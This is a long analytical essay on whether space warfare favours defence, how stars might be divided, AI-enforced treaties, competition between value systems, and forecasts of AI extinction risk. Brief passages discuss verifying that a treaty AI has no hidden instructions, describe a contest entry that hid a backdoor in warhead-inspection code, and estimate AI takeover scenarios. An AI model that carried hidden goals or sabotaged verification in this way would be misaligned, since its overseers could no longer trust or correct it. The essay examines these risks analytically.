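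Invasion ships are the least promising weapon early in a war because they have to stop. They must carry fuel for braking, and their exhaust points towards the defender for thousands of years as they slow down. Millidge, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?*, adds that a ship braking with a magnetic sail would also give itself away, because the drag would release energy in every direction. Any invaders who survived would face an enemy with a galaxy of industry nearby, while their supplies were millions of years away.

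Wiblin concludes that the universe would probably become a "stable patchwork", with each galaxy belonging to whoever settled it first. Even an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would make more of them by using its own galaxy than by spending resources on a war. An attacker that hated its neighbour might fight even if the war used more resources than it gained, but it would still be unlikely to wipe out a well-prepared defender.

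### How well the physics holds up

*Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an unsigned critique, accepts the conclusion as probably right but disputes several steps. One concerns the spreading of laser beams. A beam of wavelength λ from a mirror of width *D* spreads over a distance *L* into a spot with radius:

*r* = 1.22 × λ*L* ÷ *D*

For green light sent from Andromeda, a mirror 1,000 kilometres wide would produce a spot about 20 times as wide as the Sun. According to the critique, hitting an area a few hundred kilometres across would take a mirror 100 to 1,000 times as wide as the distance from Earth to the Sun, but its own formula gives a mirror about a third as wide as the Earth-Sun distance for a spot with a radius of 300 kilometres. An attacker might not need even a mirror of that size, because if all 10³⁵ watts came from 1,000-kilometre mirrors, the overlapping beams would still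 destroy Earth within a few hours.

Fixed targets remain in serious danger even if lasers spread across a galaxy could not coordinate fast enough to act as one, another objection in the critique. The attacker could set a firing schedule long in advance, and separate beams could hit the same planet without acting as a single laser.

The critique's objection to the claim that deflection takes little energy is weaker than it sounds. In its example, a million-tonne projectile travelling at 90% of the speed of light is one light hour from its target, and the defender must push it sideways at 25 metres per second to make it miss by 100 kilometres. The critique estimates that this takes about 10²⁰ joules, roughly what humanity now uses in two months. But the attacker needed more than a million times as much energy to launch the projectile. An attacker could still overwhelm the defence by launching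 more projectiles than the defender could track at once.

Dispersed habitats also give off as much total heat as concentrated ones, so a civilisation can't hide by spreading out. But the heat would only show an attacker where the habitats used to be, and their safety depends on where they go next.

The assumption that both sides are equal matters more. A civilisation that had just begun to settle its galaxy would be a much easier target, and a thousand galaxies acting together might exhaust the defences of one. A single self-copying machine that slipped through could also be dangerous, because its descendants might use up a planet within years. The defender would have to find it quickly among billions of stars.

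Defence dominance also protects only against enemies who want to capture what they attack. Every independent power in a settled division might be able to start one of the galaxy-wide disasters that Stone fears, such as vacuum decay, with no common government to stop it. One of Stone's readers replied that a civilisation with a working Dyson swarm would be almost impossible to wipe out unless current physics is badly wrong.

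### Why a solar system is different

The defender's advantages come mostly from distance. The table compares three distances, assuming that targets can change their speed by 100 metres per second and that the defender sees projectiles at launch.

| Distance between the two sides | Age of a laser's aim when it hits | How far the target could have moved off course | Warning of a projectile at 90% of light speed |
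|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million light years (Andromeda) | 5 million years | 1.7 light years | 280,000 years |
| 10 light years (a nearby star) | 20 years | 63 million km | 1.1 years |
| 4 light hours (the Sun to Neptune) | 8 hours | 2,900 km | 27 minutes |

Within a solar system, an attacker could watch where a shot landed and fire again the same day. A mirror one kilometre wide near the Sun could focus a beam on a spot about five kilometres across at Neptune. The solar collectors in a Dyson swarm would be especially vulnerable, because they are thin and can't move far from the star they depend on. Debris from a few broken collectors might also destroy many more, since even an undamaged swarm needs constant steering to prevent collisions.

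People also disagree about whether war near Earth favours attackers or defenders. According to Inkstick's *With Starlink Ukraine Is Making Space a Defensive Domain*, networks of thousands of satellites are shifting the advantage to defenders. Some military theorists argue that orbit favours attackers, because defenders there have nowhere to hide and no fortified positions. Even if defenders have the advantage now, new weapons could change that, as they have on land.

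Even if rivals could eventually each hold galaxies securely, we would know little about whether they would share the Sun peacefully. They would first have to get through a period in which none of them was secure and attacking might benefit the attacker.

### Who gets which stars

If star systems are easy to defend, the first owners can keep them indefinitely. MacAskill argues in his essay for Forethought that the rule for dividing up the stars could therefore shape the whole future. Later sales and gifts might change who owns some of them, but what each actor could buy or give away would depend on what it started with.

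Suppose a bloc has 60% of the world's capacity to launch probes, 40% of its wealth and 10% of its people. Its share of the stars would depend heavily on the rule:

| Rule | What decides each share | The bloc's share |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | Launch capacity | 60% |
| Auction | Wealth | 40% |
| A negotiated equal share per person | Population | 10% |

First come, first served needs no agreement, so it is what happens if talks fail. It also encourages everyone to launch before they have thought carefully about what they are sending. They would hurry mainly because a rival might get there first, since the expansion of space gives them little reason to. A bloc that expected to lose the race might attack the launchers while they were still close enough to hit.

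An auction could avoid the race, but someone would have to stop people from taking stars without paying. An auction would also turn a temporary difference in wealth into a permanent one. The organisers could reduce this problem by sharing the proceeds equally, although people who needed money urgently might still give up vast resources for very little.

The parties could negotiate a division based on any principle. An equal split of the stars within reach would give each person alive today about 250 billion, as many as there are in the Milky Way. But the bloc in the table would probably not accept 10% if it expected to take 60%, unless it thought a race would probably lead to a ruinous war. Bargaining would probably end somewhere between what the parties considered fair and what each could get by force. MacAskill also warns that a principled rule could rest on a mistake, and the results of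 that mistake would last just as long.

### Treaties that AI enforces

A fair division is worth little if the strongest party can break it later. In Assadi's example, two countries agree that one of them has a 60% chance of winning a war. Both could do better by splitting the disputed resources 60 to 40 without fighting. But the weaker country may refuse, because the stronger one could use its new resources to demand more next year.

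Countries can help deter cheating on a treaty by depositing money with a third party and losing it if they are caught. If a country would gain *G* by cheating, and the chance of being caught is *p*, it has no financial reason to cheat when its deposit is larger than *G*/*p*. With a 50% chance of being caught, the deposit would have to be more than twice the gain. But for a treaty about the whole galaxy, no deposit would be large enough, and no third party would be strong enough to hold it.

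MacAskill proposes that an AGI could enforce a treaty much as it could enforce a ruler's constitution. Two countries would train the AGI together and make all their military and police AI systems obey the treaty. If one government ordered an attack, its own forces would refuse. The treaty wouldn't have to last forever to be worth signing, since both sides would benefit from avoiding a war.

Before either country could safely rely on this, it would need to know that:

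- the AGI really has the goal of enforcing the treaty, and has no hidden instructions;
- every armed robot and police system in both countries obeys the treaty;
- neither country has secret weapons, or secret factories that could make them; and
- nobody can change the systems after the inspectors leave.

MacAskill thinks future researchers could check an AGI's goals by reading them from its neural network. Current methods are far from good enough, and inspecting the network would not reveal a hidden factory.

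If several parties build the system together, one of them could secretly sabotage it. The Underhanded C Contest challenges programmers to hide malicious behaviour in code that looks innocent. In 2015, its organisers worked with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, on a scenario in which two states inspect each other's warheads. The program had to answer yes only if an object closely matched a real warhead. The winning entry changed how much data the program analysed during an inspection, so an object with very little nuclear material could pass. A state could have used this trick to get credit for dismantling weapons it still had. Assadi adds that large neural networks may be much harder to check than ordinary code.

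These difficulties make near-perfect treaties doubtful in the early years of AGI but don't rule them out later. Inspection would be easiest while everyone was still in one solar system. Once probes had left, they would be too far to inspect, so each would have to carry a copy of the treaty AI that both sides had checked before launch.

If one treaty AI controlled every weapon, it might also count as a singleton, because it could block any threat to the agreement. Assadi notes that the boundary between a world government and strong coordination is unclear, and gives the early United States as an example. The difference matters less in practice if the treaty AI can only protect each party's share, not reassign it.

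### What could still move power

A new weapon could end a period of strong defence. Castles and trenches protected defenders until attackers found ways to overcome them. At technological maturity there would be few discoveries left to make, but nobody could be certain of having reached it. A ruler might still lose everything to a new discovery after 100,000 years without one.

Strong defences also can't keep out ideas. A message travels at the speed of light and takes very little energy to send, and a population that found it convincing might surrender without a fight. Defenders could refuse to listen to their neighbours, but they would then lose the benefits of trade and cooperation.

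Trade could slowly change each actor's share of resources even if nobody broke an agreement. Suppose an actor with 1% of all resources saved more than the others, and the ratio of its holdings to everyone else's combined grew by 0.001% a year. It would own half of everything after about 460,000 years. Trade between galaxies might be hard because moving matter takes so much energy, but an actor could buy the right to use distant resources where they were. Owners who noticed the shift could refuse to sell.

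Internal splits might be the hardest to prevent. A galaxy like the Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across, and the same distances that protect it from invaders would protect a remote region that broke away. Defence dominance could therefore turn a few large shares into many small ones, which anyone would be unlikely to reunite. Power would keep shifting until each share was small or loyal enough to stay together.

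Values can also change without any territory changing hands. An owner might redesign its mind or hand control to successors with different values. Error correction and checks against older copies could slow this down, but they wouldn't affect changes the owner welcomed.

### Could flux last after technological maturity?

Power tends to settle if actors can lose everything and no new ones appear. If two powers started with 50 star systems each and fought wars in which each had an even chance of taking one system from the other, one of them would hold all 100 after an average of 2,500 wars. At one war per century, that would take 250,000 years, which is very short compared with the life of a galaxy.

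The contest could last far longer if third parties always helped the weaker side, or if new powers kept breaking away from old ones. Even without new technology, three kinds of army might dominate in turn if the first beat the second, the second beat the third, and the third beat the first. But the powers would also have endless chances to stop. One might win outright, or they might agree on a treaty that AI could enforce, or spread out until attacking was no longer worthwhile.

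Whether they would stay settled depends on how long such arrangements last. If periods of flux last *F* years on average and settled periods last *S* years, then over a very long time the share spent in flux is:

*F* ÷ (*F* + *S*)

If periods of settled power and periods of shifting power both last 10,000 years on average, power is shifting half the time. If the settled periods last a million years instead, that share falls to about 1%. Power can keep shifting indefinitely only if every kind of settlement eventually fails, including a single ruler, a treaty and a division of power with strong defences.

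Technological maturity makes continued shifts in power less likely, because it ends the flow of new inventions that upset most earlier balances of power. Internal splits and changes of values could still occur, so maturity doesn't guarantee that power will settle. It is more plausible that power keeps shifting during a long transition than that it shifts forever, although the transition could last longer than any civilisation so far.

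One of Stone's readers pointed out that the expansion of space will eventually cut the Local Group of galaxies off from the rest of the universe, after which no one outside could attack, trade with or persuade anyone inside it. Rivals within the group could still reach one another, though, so power could keep shifting between them for as long as they had fuel.

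## Which values gain ground while competition continues?

While power keeps shifting, values that help their holders grow or fight can spread, displacing other values. This matters even if the shifting eventually stops, because a treaty or a division of the stars would then preserve whatever mix of values competition had produced.

In his 2025 talk *Can Goodness Compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks whether good values could compete successfully over the long run after AGI. He suggests that competition might erode things such as consciousness, pleasure, beauty, leisure and concern for the weak. He is optimistic that agreements could prevent much of the damage, but he thinks some rivals, especially agents that want power for its own sake, may have an advantage that no agreement can remove.

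### Labour, values and what they are for

Suppose a parent hires a guard to protect a child. The guard does the work, the parent's values determine its goal, and the child is the person it is meant to benefit. Today one person often fills all three roles by working toward their own goals for their own benefit.

Carlsmith distinguishes the three because AI could separate them. He thinks biological humans would be hopelessly uncompetitive at almost every job once AI was advanced enough. But AI workers could earn money and fight wars on people's behalf, then hand over the proceeds for people to spend as they liked. Human values could then stay competitive even though human labour was not. He finds this picture strange and doubts that a mind's goals separate so neatly from its abilities, but he uses it to isolate the problem that interests him.

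Carlsmith also sets aside the difficulty of making AI pursue the right goals. If building a trustworthy AI takes extra time and money, people who skip that work will gain ground. He asks whether good values would still lose if AI could pursue any goal equally well.

### Races that everyone would like to stop

Some contests leave every participant worse off. Two countries that fear each other may both build huge arsenals, although both would rather have small ones and spend the money on other things. Agreement can end such a contest because everyone wants it to end, and Carlsmith hopes that better technology will make promises easier to enforce. He thinks *Meditations on Moloch*, Scott Alexander's well-known essay on destructive competition, does not distinguish clearly enough between these contests and ones that favour bad values.

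*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) describes such a race for the stars. Hanson assumes that nobody can enforce ownership of an unclaimed star, so it goes to whoever lands first. He also assumes that colonists differ in their values and are free to act on them. Those who linger fall behind, and after enough generations only the colonists who advance as fast as possible remain at the front.

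The model works as follows. Each colony grows for a while and then launches *N* probes. On average, it must launch *A* probes for one to survive the journey. If each hop covers a distance *x*, and the time from one landing to the next is *T*, the colonists at the very front are those with:

the largest *x*/*T* for which *N*/*A* ≥ 1

The condition means that each colony at least replaces itself. A colony with more than one surviving probe could have launched its probes sooner or sent them farther, so competition pushes the number of surviving probes per colony down to one.

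Suppose a colony doubles its resources every year, and its probes take 20 years to reach a star ten light years away. If it waits 30 years before launching, about a thousand of its probes survive. If it waits 20 years, it can launch about a thousandth as many, and about one survives. Including travel time, the patient colonists take 50 years per hop and the hasty ones take 40, so after a million years the hasty ones are 50,000 light years ahead.

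Colonists in Hanson's model would also use enormous amounts of resources to make their probes tougher. To them, a million probes that can get through twice as much are worth a trillion ordinary ones. Few colonists would stay far behind the front, and any stragglers would hurry to catch up. Colonists would therefore leave a great deal of material unused because it would take too long to extract.

Colonists who wanted to live around the stars they reached would all do better if they agreed to slow down. They would have to agree early, because the effort needed to catch settlers who slip ahead grows roughly exponentially with their lead, as Hanson pointed out in a mailing-list exchange about the model. They would also have to agree while they still wanted something besides speed. After thousands of generations of selection, those at the front might want nothing else, and so would have no reason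 to agree.

The number of generations is therefore crucial. *Space races*, a paper on settling the universe quickly, notes that Hanson's colonists make short hops, which allows many rounds of selection. Armstrong and Sandberg's long-range plan needs only two or three generations, which would allow few. However, *Space races* warns that this plan was not designed for maximum speed, so competition within the civilisation might lead it to expand differently.

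### Could good values copy the winner?

Agreement does not help if competition favours one side's values and that side does not want to stop. Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, examines the idea that competition will not favour one side's values, because agents with good values can copy any strategy their rivals use. The name comes from game theory. In games where an extra move can never hurt, the second player cannot have a guaranteed way to win, because the first player could make any opening move and then use the same strategy.

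Carlsmith illustrates the assumption with an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and a rival whose goal is to create as much happiness as possible. Both need energy, factories and weapons, and they could behave identically until the last step, when one makes paperclips and the other makes happy minds. If groups could always copy each other's strategies this well, one that began with 99% of the world's resources should be able to end with about 99%.

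Carlsmith gives several reasons why good agents might fail to copy the most effective strategy. It might require lying, stealing or torture, which they may refuse to do. It might also depend on exploiting people or ruling them by force, which would destroy some of what the good agents were competing for. Liberal societies have done well for about a century, but Carlsmith considers this weak evidence about which of all possible political systems are the most competitive. Moral limits can be useful, since others are more willing to trade with someone who keeps promises. This advantage would disappear once a rival was strong enough to take what it wanted without trading.

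Good agents may also have to protect fragile humans. Feeding people would take a negligible share of the Sun's energy, but protecting them would be harder, because they can't dodge a laser beam or be restored from a backup. An enemy could threaten them to win concessions from the agents protecting them, while an AI that cared about nothing so fragile couldn't be pressured in this way.

A rival that didn't mind value drift could save the resources needed to check its copies and successors. But its original values would not necessarily spread. Its territory would pass to successors with many different values, and competition would then favour whichever grew fastest. Values that didn't help with winning would therefore lose out, including any such values the rival started with.

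Some values may be easier to promote than others. Copying a rival's most persuasive arguments would not help, because those arguments support the rival's values. Agents that think less before acting may also gain an advantage, even when they make mistakes by their own standards. Humans may be at a disadvantage too if they do not understand a superhuman strategy well enough to copy it. A trustworthy AI could carry out the strategy for them, but only if it could work out what they would want on reflection and act on that, rather than on whatever they asked for that day.

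Many of these disadvantages could affect bad agents too. An AI that wants paperclips has good reason to fear value drift, and it might have its own scruples or something fragile to protect. One of Carlsmith's listeners made a similar point, and Carlsmith conceded that his argument was "a little cheat-sy" because he could choose the rival from all possible value systems. Good values would almost certainly be at a disadvantage against at least one of them, so the practical question is whether such a rival will ever exist.

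### Agents that want power for its own sake

Carlsmith worries most about rivals that want to grow and consume resources as fast as possible, and have no further use for what they take. He calls them locusts, though he later regretted comparing them to pests and suggested "power maximiser" instead. An AI that wanted paperclips would gladly agree with its rivals to expand more slowly, because it could have made paperclips from any galaxy it burned to reach the next one 1% faster. A power maximiser would reject the agreement, because it would lose nothing it cared about by burning the galaxy.

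Nobody would have to build such an agent deliberately. People often start by wanting money or influence as a means to something else and end up wanting it for itself. If these people try harder to get it, competition will favour them, and each generation may come a little closer than the last to purely maximising power. Carlsmith mentions the philosopher Nick Land, who thinks capitalism is already heading this way.

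However, good agents could copy almost everything a power-maximiser does in a race. They could rush to the most distant galaxies, use the stars only for speed while the race lasted, and begin building happy lives once no more stars were within reach. Their probes would have to carry a few extra instructions. If the extra weight slowed them by one part in a trillion, they would be a hundredth of a light year behind after travelling ten billion light years, which is far less than the usual distance between neighbouring stars.

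This plan takes great patience, and the settlers' values would have to survive the whole race. It would also not save anything consumed during the race. A power-maximiser could still gain an advantage by using up things that its rivals would preserve even at the risk of losing the race.

### How much a small advantage matters

Two simple models give very different answers about whether a 1% advantage is enough to take over. In the first, everyone's resources grow exponentially. Let *r* be the ratio of a group's resources to everyone else's, and *g* the extra growth of that ratio in each period. After *t* periods:

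*r*(*t*) = *r*(0) × (1 + *g*)ᵗ

If a group has 1% of all resources, the ratio of its resources to everyone else's is 1 to 99. If that ratio grows by 1% per period, the group holds half of all resources after ln 99 ÷ ln 1.01 ≈ 460 periods, and 99% after another 460.

| Starting share | Extra growth per period | Periods until the group holds half |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | About 4,600 |
| 1% | 1% | About 460 |
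| 1% | 10% | About 48 |
| One in a million | 1% | About 1,390 |

A group that starts with one millionth of all resources instead of 1% takes only about three times as long to reach half. A rare set of values could therefore take over if its advantage lasted long enough, but growth may run out first. The Sun gives off about 2 × 10¹³ times as much energy as humanity now uses, which leaves room for about 44 doublings. If a group started with 1%, everyone else's resources doubled every period, and the ratio of the group's resources to theirs grew by 1% each time, the group would hold only about 1.5% when the Sun was in full use. If everyone else's resources grew by just 3% per period, reaching that point would take hundreds more periods and the group would pass half, because slow growth gives selection more time to work than an industrial explosion does.

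In the second model, civilisations settle space at a limited speed. The volume they reach grows with the cube of their speed, so a civilisation that expands 1% faster covers about 3% more volume (1.01³ ≈ 1.03). If two civilisations set out together and each takes half the sky, a permanent 1% speed advantage gives the faster one only 50.7% of the total volume.

The result changes if both head for the same stars. At 80% of the speed of light, the slower settlers reach a star 1,000 light years away about 12 years after their rivals. If the first arrivals can keep what they claim, the slower settlers get nothing there or beyond. In his essay *The Great Filter*, Hanson similarly expects that colonists who travel too slowly, linger too long or choose not to multiply will be outnumbered.

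A head start can protect slower settlers for a while. If they leave 1,000 years earlier, rivals who are 1% faster catch up after about 81,000 light years, most of the way across the Milky Way. To stay ahead for 81 million light years, they would need a head start of a million years. An agreement about who goes in which direction would therefore help them far more than a slightly better engine.

The speed of light also limits how far anyone can pull ahead. Settlers who already travel at 99% of it can never face a rival more than about 1% faster. By the rocket equation, a probe that travels at 99.9% of light speed and brakes with antimatter needs more than 25 times the launch energy of one that travels at 99%. But with Armstrong and Sandberg's 30-gram replicators, that would only raise the energy needed to reach billions of galaxies from about two hours of the Sun's output to between two and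 three days. Good settlers could spare that much energy, and a power-maximiser willing to burn a whole galaxy would gain very little more speed. Burning resources would be a bigger advantage if replicators had to weigh hundreds of tonnes, or if probes had to be much tougher to survive the dust.

### Life among the power-maximisers

Bostrom has long feared that competition could produce a technically brilliant economy with nobody in it to enjoy the results. Minds might hand one task after another to specialised programs that feel nothing, because the programs work faster. Art, jokes and leisure would also disappear if they no longer helped anyone compete.

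In the growth model above, if consciousness slowed a mind's growth by even 1% per period, unconscious competitors could go from 1% of all resources to half in about 460 periods. But if consciousness comes automatically with the ability to model oneself and the world, competitors could not grow faster by removing it. Carlsmith considers this an open question and thinks a world of power-maximisers might contain a great deal of consciousness.

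Life at Hanson's frontier could still be grim if the minds on board its probes can suffer. Each colony sends out as many probes as it can, and on average only one survives, so almost all of those minds would die on the way. But probes would mostly carry fuel, shields and machinery, and their computers might stay switched off for nearly the whole trip, so there might be very little experience during the flight.

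Hanson (2008) argues in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that the personalities of future colonists depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. Colonists might strip their surroundings as fast as possible or try to disturb them as little as possible. In nature, genes cooperate within a body and animals within a tribe, but there is little coordination on a larger scale. If colonists coordinate no better than that, the personalities that spread fastest will dominate the frontier.

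Carlsmith gives several reasons why such a world might be less bleak than one overrun by mindless machines. Power-maximisers would need to build spaceships and outwit intelligent enemies, so they would have to keep learning. A simple replicator might spread for a time without much intelligence, but he expects it to lose to smarter competitors eventually. Competition might also produce a changing variety of strategies, as it does in an ecosystem, instead of endless copies of one design.

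Carlsmith is less hopeful about other goods. Cooperation can have advantages, but these give the strong little reason to be kind to the weak. He doubts that whatever works well will also be beautiful, as some people hope, and gives missiles as a counterexample. Markets reward sellers for satisfying others, but only others who have money. Two unconscious AIs, one that wants staples and one that wants paperclips, could both gain from trade even if the world contained nobody whose welfare mattered.

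Carlsmith suggests that people might feel about such a future roughly as they feel about nature today. That comparison is only mildly reassuring, since wild animals often starve or are eaten alive. He thinks unlimited competition could plausibly be very bad, and that this is reason enough not to simply let it happen.

### Greenblatt's estimate of the loss

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research replied to Carlsmith on the Effective Altruism Forum that power-maximisers would probably not burn most of the galaxy's resources. He sees perhaps an 80% chance that defence will be dominant in space in most respects, so he estimates that doing nothing about power-maximisers would lose about 20% of the future's value on average.

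This estimate assumes that all the future's value is lost if defence is weak and none is lost if defence is strong. Either assumption could be wrong. If power-maximisers would destroy only half the value where defence is weak, the expected loss falls from 20% to 10%. Strong defences protect only stars that someone already holds, so power-maximisers could still gain by reaching unclaimed stars first. If they got a tenth of the value that way where defence is strong, the original 20% loss would rise to 28% (20% + 80% × 10%).

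Greenblatt recognises part of this problem. He adds that a race to launch probes could disadvantage people who want to stop and think, and that someone with few resources might destroy everything by triggering vacuum decay. He considers both dangers comparable to that of power-maximising values unless people take serious precautions. He also agrees with Carlsmith that serious precautions against power-maximisers are necessary if defence is weak, and for as long as nobody knows whether it is.

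### Restraint and the danger of tyranny

The obvious remedy is to stop power-maximisers from arising or to keep them small. A government might forbid anyone to create them, or limit population growth, weapons, new technology and the settlement of space. Carlsmith concludes that the best futures probably require a lot of this restraint, but he fears what it could involve. He compares it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because a prophecy said they would overthrow him.

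Restraint may turn out much worse than the version its supporters tend to imagine. The authority that enforces the limits could become a dictatorship, or it could protect incompetent institutions from anyone who might replace them. Even a well-meaning authority would have to prevent harmful changes in values without preventing people from learning and changing their minds.

Restraining competition could lead to a tyranny that destroys all of the future's value. Even if restraint otherwise worked perfectly, it would be worthwhile only if the chance of such a tyranny were smaller than the share of value that unrestrained competition would destroy. Using Greenblatt's 20% for that share, the chance would have to be below 20%. If restraint prevented only half the loss, the chance would have to be below about 11%. This is a reason to prefer narrow limits to broad ones, because a government that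 controls all growth and reproduction has far more power to abuse than one that forbids a single kind of AI.

One of Carlsmith's listeners proposed a narrow rule of this sort, under which people could create agents with any values except power-maximising ones. Carlsmith replied that this would help if the dangerous values covered such a small range, but that people would first have to check the other ways in which copying could fail. The rule would also be hard to enforce. If good agents copied power-maximisers during a race, nobody could tell the two apart by their behaviour. Inspectors would have to read an AI's goals directly, which they cannot yet do reliably, or the government would have to forbid the behaviour itself, which would restrict everyone.

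Hanson worries more about restraining competition than about competition itself. *Earth: A Status Report*, his reply to Alexander's essay, repeats his warning that central rulers may block distant colonies. A government set up to keep power-maximisers out of the galaxy could therefore keep everyone out. Dividing space among groups before any probes launch would require less control, because each group could live as it liked in its own region. But someone would have to check every probe before it left, and each group would have to keep power-maximising values from developing in its region for billions of years.

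Societies already limit competition without abolishing it, for example by banning child labour while letting companies compete in other ways. Carlsmith accepts that his conclusion resembles this compromise, and says the right answer may sometimes be boring. He also accepts that a civilisation that limited competition at home could lose to power-maximising aliens that did not, though he suspects none are close enough to matter. A civilisation less sure of this could keep strong defences, but it would have to trust whoever controlled them.

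## How likely is each ending, and what changes the odds?

Nobody can estimate the chances of these endings well. Experts have published forecasts of the harm AI might do this century, but apparently nobody has surveyed them on whether a winner would expand or whether power would ever settle. A probability tree can still show which uncertainties matter most, because each step affects every ending after it.

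### A tree with invented numbers

The tree below needs four numbers. All four are invented to show how the arithmetic works, and none is an estimate:

- humanity survives: 80%;
- one actor gains lasting control, if humanity survives: 50%;
- that actor does not expand: 10%; and
- power keeps shifting, if nobody gains control: 30%.

The chance of an ending is the product of the probabilities along its path. Continuing flux requires that humanity survives (0.8), nobody gains control (0.5), and no division of power lasts (0.3), so its chance is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 12%. The first row of the table gives the result for every ending, and each later row changes one probability.

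| Number changed | Extinction | Winner that does not expand | Winner that expands | Continuing flux | Settled division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 4% | 36% | 12% | 28% |
| Survival rises to 90% | 10% | 4.5% | 40.5% | 13.5% | 31.5% |
| Control by one actor rises to 70% | 20% | 5.6% | 50.4% | 7.2% | 16.8% |
| Staying at home rises to 30% | 20% | 12% | 28% | 12% | 28% |
| Lasting flux falls to 10% | 20% | 4% | 36% | 4% | 36% |

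Only the chance of survival affects all five endings. Changing it makes the four endings without extinction more or less likely in the same proportion, so preventing extinction also makes continuing flux slightly more likely. The last two numbers each shift probability between two endings. Tripling the chance that a winner does not expand makes that ending only eight percentage points more likely, because there has to be a winner first.

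The four numbers depend on one another. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) warns that a war or pandemic that killed billions without causing extinction could destroy existing democracies and leave the survivors less trusting and cooperative. That would make a dictatorship more likely and treaties harder to agree on.

### Splitting the extinction branch

The 20% chance of extinction covers very different futures. Suppose a fifth of extinctions leave no working AI because people died while machines still needed them. In the other four fifths, suppose the surviving AIs are as likely as the actors in the main tree to produce a single winner, stay at home or keep competing.

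| After humanity dies out | Chance |
|---|---|
| No working AI remains | 4% |
| One AI takes control and expands | 7.2% |
| One AI takes control and stays at home | 0.8% |
| Several AIs each keep their share | 5.6% |
| Several AIs compete and power keeps shifting | 2.4% |

The chance of a winner that does not expand is 4.8%, and the chance that power never settles is 14.4%. Both figures include some futures in which humans go extinct, so adding them to the 20% chance of extinction counts those futures twice. The sum is 39.2%, which is 3.2 percentage points higher than the 36% chance that at least one of the three endings happens.

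AIs would probably not have the same chances of staying in the solar system after an extinction. An AI whose industry had made Earth uninhabitable would probably want a lot of energy, so it would be unlikely to use only the Sun's. If only 1% of such AIs stayed in the solar system, the 0.8% in the table would fall to 0.08%. An AI that killed people only because they threatened it might have much more modest goals.

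### What experts have estimated

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. The median researcher gave about a 5% chance of extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. That estimate predates three years of rapid progress in AI. AI Impacts has run the survey four times, most recently in 2024, according to its *FAQ*.

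The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives more recent forecasts. The institute questions a panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate short-term predictions. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked its panel how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The panel considered two scenarios for 2030. In the slow one, AI is only a capable assistant, and in the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work.

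| Catastrophe happens by | Median expert, slow progress | Median expert, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These forecasts concern a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity within five years, which would still leave more than seven billion people alive. An expert who gives this a 10% chance should give a sudden extinction caused by AI a lower one. But a slow decline over a century might never kill a tenth of the population in any five years, so the question could fail to cover gradual extinction at all. Some forecasters expected smaller disasters to lead governments to impose protective rules before anything so deadly happened.

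People who work on these risks give higher numbers. In February 2026, 59 leaders and researchers in AI safety and related fields estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25% and the mean was 34%, with answers from 5% to 95%. One respondent put extinction alone below 10% and thought disempowerment much more likely. The respondents were attending an invitation-only meeting about existential risk, and people who thought the risk negligible would have little reason to attend. A critic also complained that the organisers had invited people with similar views.

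| Who answered | When | What they estimated | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,778 AI researchers | Autumn 2023 | Extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction | About 5% |
| AI experts on the forecasting panel | May to June 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of people by 2100 | 2% or 10%, depending on progress |
| 59 people working on existential risk | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |

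Individual estimates also vary enormously around the medians. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute report that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts went through four stages of discussion and forecasting in the institute's 2022 tournament on existential risk. Even without the seven people who answered zero, the middle 90% of estimates for extinction from AI by 2100 still ran from about one in a million to 37%.

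Another way to estimate the chance of extinction is to multiply the chance of an AI takeover by the chance that a takeover would kill everyone. In 2026, one AI safety researcher put the chance of a takeover within ten years at about 35%, and mostly agreed with Redwood Research's 25% chance of extinction after a takeover. Multiplying these gives about a 9% chance that a takeover within the decade leads to extinction, although some of the deaths could come much later. Halving the chance of a takeover would halve the result.

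### Endings without a survey

None of these groups estimated the chance that a winner would leave the galaxy unused or that power would shift indefinitely. The closest published forecast about control concerns individual countries. If AI progresses rapidly, the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gives about a 25% chance that two of the eight largest democratic economies will have become authoritarian by 2040. That would not imply a single world ruler, since several dictatorships could compete for centuries.

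Forecasts that stop in 2100 also end too early to answer these questions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median superforecaster expects AGI in 2047, if it arrives this century. If a winner launched probes that year at a tenth of the speed of light, they would reach only the nearest stars by 2100. An observer in 2100 might be unable to tell a slowly expanding winner from one that had decided not to expand.

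In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill expects one country or alliance to become far more powerful than all the others, even if no small group seizes power, but he gives no probability. Greenblatt gives an 80% chance that defence will be dominant in space. That is relevant to the last step of the tree, though power could keep shifting even if defence is dominant.

In 2022, an AI safety researcher estimated how good the future would be if humans somehow never built superintelligence. The researcher gave humans a 20% chance of keeping their part of the universe, and an 80% chance of losing it to aliens or alien-built AI. If humans did keep it, the estimates implied about an 82% chance of a future at least as good as a universe full of flourishing human civilisations. The researcher called these odds off-the-cuff.

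That optimism assumed dissatisfied groups could always leave and try a new way of life elsewhere. The researcher saw a large chance that, without this freedom, humanity would get stuck in a bad state and never make much use of the stars. On this view, a ban on expansion could make life worse at home as well as leave resources unused.

MacAskill also estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in the long-run future's value. Variance measures uncertainty as the average squared distance of the possible values from their mean. Suppose there is a 20% chance of extinction, which is worth 0, a 40% chance of a surviving future worth 20, and a 40% chance of one worth 100. The variance is then 1,856. Learning whether humanity has survived reduces it to 1,280 on average, a drop of 31%.

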